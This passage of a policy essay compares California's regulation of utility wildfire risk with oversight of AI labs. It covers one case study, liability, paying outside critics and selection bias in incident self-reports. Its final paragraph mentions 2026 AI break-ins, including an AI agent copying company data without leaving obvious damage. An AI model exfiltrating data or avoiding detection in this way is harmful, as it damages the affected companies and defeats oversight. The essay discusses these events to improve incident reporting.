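Joseph made one of the first detailed comparisons between California's utilities and AI labs. It was one of several dozen case studies that came out of Karnofsky's call, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded. Joseph spent about 65 hours researching and writing it, including interviews with four people: Michael Wara, a Stanford scholar who also advised Energy Safety; Melissa Semcer, a former deputy director of Energy Safety; Tom Long, the legal strategy director at The Utility Reform Network; and Marc Joseph, a retired law firm partner and the writer's father.

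The study's main conclusion is that good standards take a long time. Rules took roughly five to ten years or more to meaningfully affect all the utilities after it was clear that the risk of catastrophic fires was growing. Utilities tended not to take extreme risks seriously until they had caused a disaster themselves, and regulators rarely forced them to. The fires of 2007 changed SDG&E but had little effect on how the state regulated PG&E.

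Events in 2026 only partly fit this conclusion. California took OpenAI to court within months, much faster than it acted on utilities after 2007. But the law that didn't cover the break-in hasn't changed.

Joseph also concluded that liability had influenced the utilities far more than penalties had, but not enough to make PG&E safe. SDG&E's history supports this, although the same liability produced very different behavior at different companies. Wara suggested making executives wait ten years or more for part of their pay, so they would lose money if their decisions led to a disaster. That might suit AI labs too, since someone who approves a risky model could easily have left by the time it does harm.

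One of the study's less familiar ideas is to pay outside critics. The CPUC compensates people and groups that contribute substantially to its proceedings. The advocates who asked in 2008 for reports on every fire estimated that they had received close to $700,000 by 2020. They had also asked for detailed maps of fire-prone areas, and the CPUC finally required a weaker form of these in 2018. A similar fund for AI could support groups like The Midas Project, which noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers even though it had no power to demand records.

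Two of the study's four interviewees had worked for or advised Energy Safety, and Joseph acknowledges that this may have made them too favorable to the agency. None of the four was from a utility or an AI lab. All four thought oversight had greatly improved, and a little over 14 months later Edison's tower started the Eaton Fire. The fire doesn't prove them wrong, because fires can still happen when the risk is lower. But one of them also thought that computer models of fire risk handled average fires better than extreme ones.

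The study also predates SB 53 and the AI break-ins of 2026, so it could only suggest parallels with AI. It lists features that the two industries might share, such as a few companies creating most of the risk, and warns that some could turn into differences. At least one already has, since Joseph compared the utilities' certificates to a license and SB 53 created no equivalent.

### The reports that no fire tested

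Nearly all of this evidence is skewed because people investigate a utility's paperwork most closely after a deadly fire. They find the bad reports that came before fires, but they rarely look as hard at accurate reports on lines that didn't start one.

Studying only the fires can make self-reports look less reliable than they are. Suppose, as a made-up example, that utilities report 10,000 stretches of line as safe, and 1,000 of those reports are wrong. A line with a wrong report has a 1% chance of starting a serious fire, and a line with a correct one has a 0.1% chance. On average, there will be ten fires on lines with wrong reports and nine on lines with correct ones. Someone who studied only the fires would find that more than half were on lines with wrong reports, and might conclude that most self-reports are worthless, even though 90% of them were right.

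Investigators search harder after a disaster. When PG&E inspected its lines more closely after the Camp Fire, it also found thousands of problems on lines that were not involved in the fire.

Filip's re-inspections are a better guide to how common errors were, because his team checked lines without waiting for a fire. In 2021 PG&E's tree work was mostly accurate, but its inspectors had missed something, usually minor, on nearly half of the steel structures the team reviewed. The error rate for self-reports can therefore vary even within one company in one year.

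The bias matters less for the table of seven failures than it might seem. One worn hook shows that an inspection method can miss a deadly hazard, and one break-in shows that a reporting rule can leave out a serious incident, but we can't infer from either how often such failures happen. A strong match in the table therefore means that labs can fail in the same way as utilities, but it isn't evidence that they fail as often.

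Choosing SDG&E as the success story creates the opposite bias. It is well known because it spent heavily and then had no repeat of its 2007 fires. Another utility might have spent just as much and still become known as a failure because of one unlucky windstorm.

Serious incidents probably make up more of the unreported cases at AI labs than at utilities. A large fire is impossible to overlook, and investigators usually look for its cause, but an AI agent can copy a company's data without leaving obvious damage. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, and a smaller company might not have noticed the attack. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its old records, so a lab that never searched could have just as many and report none.
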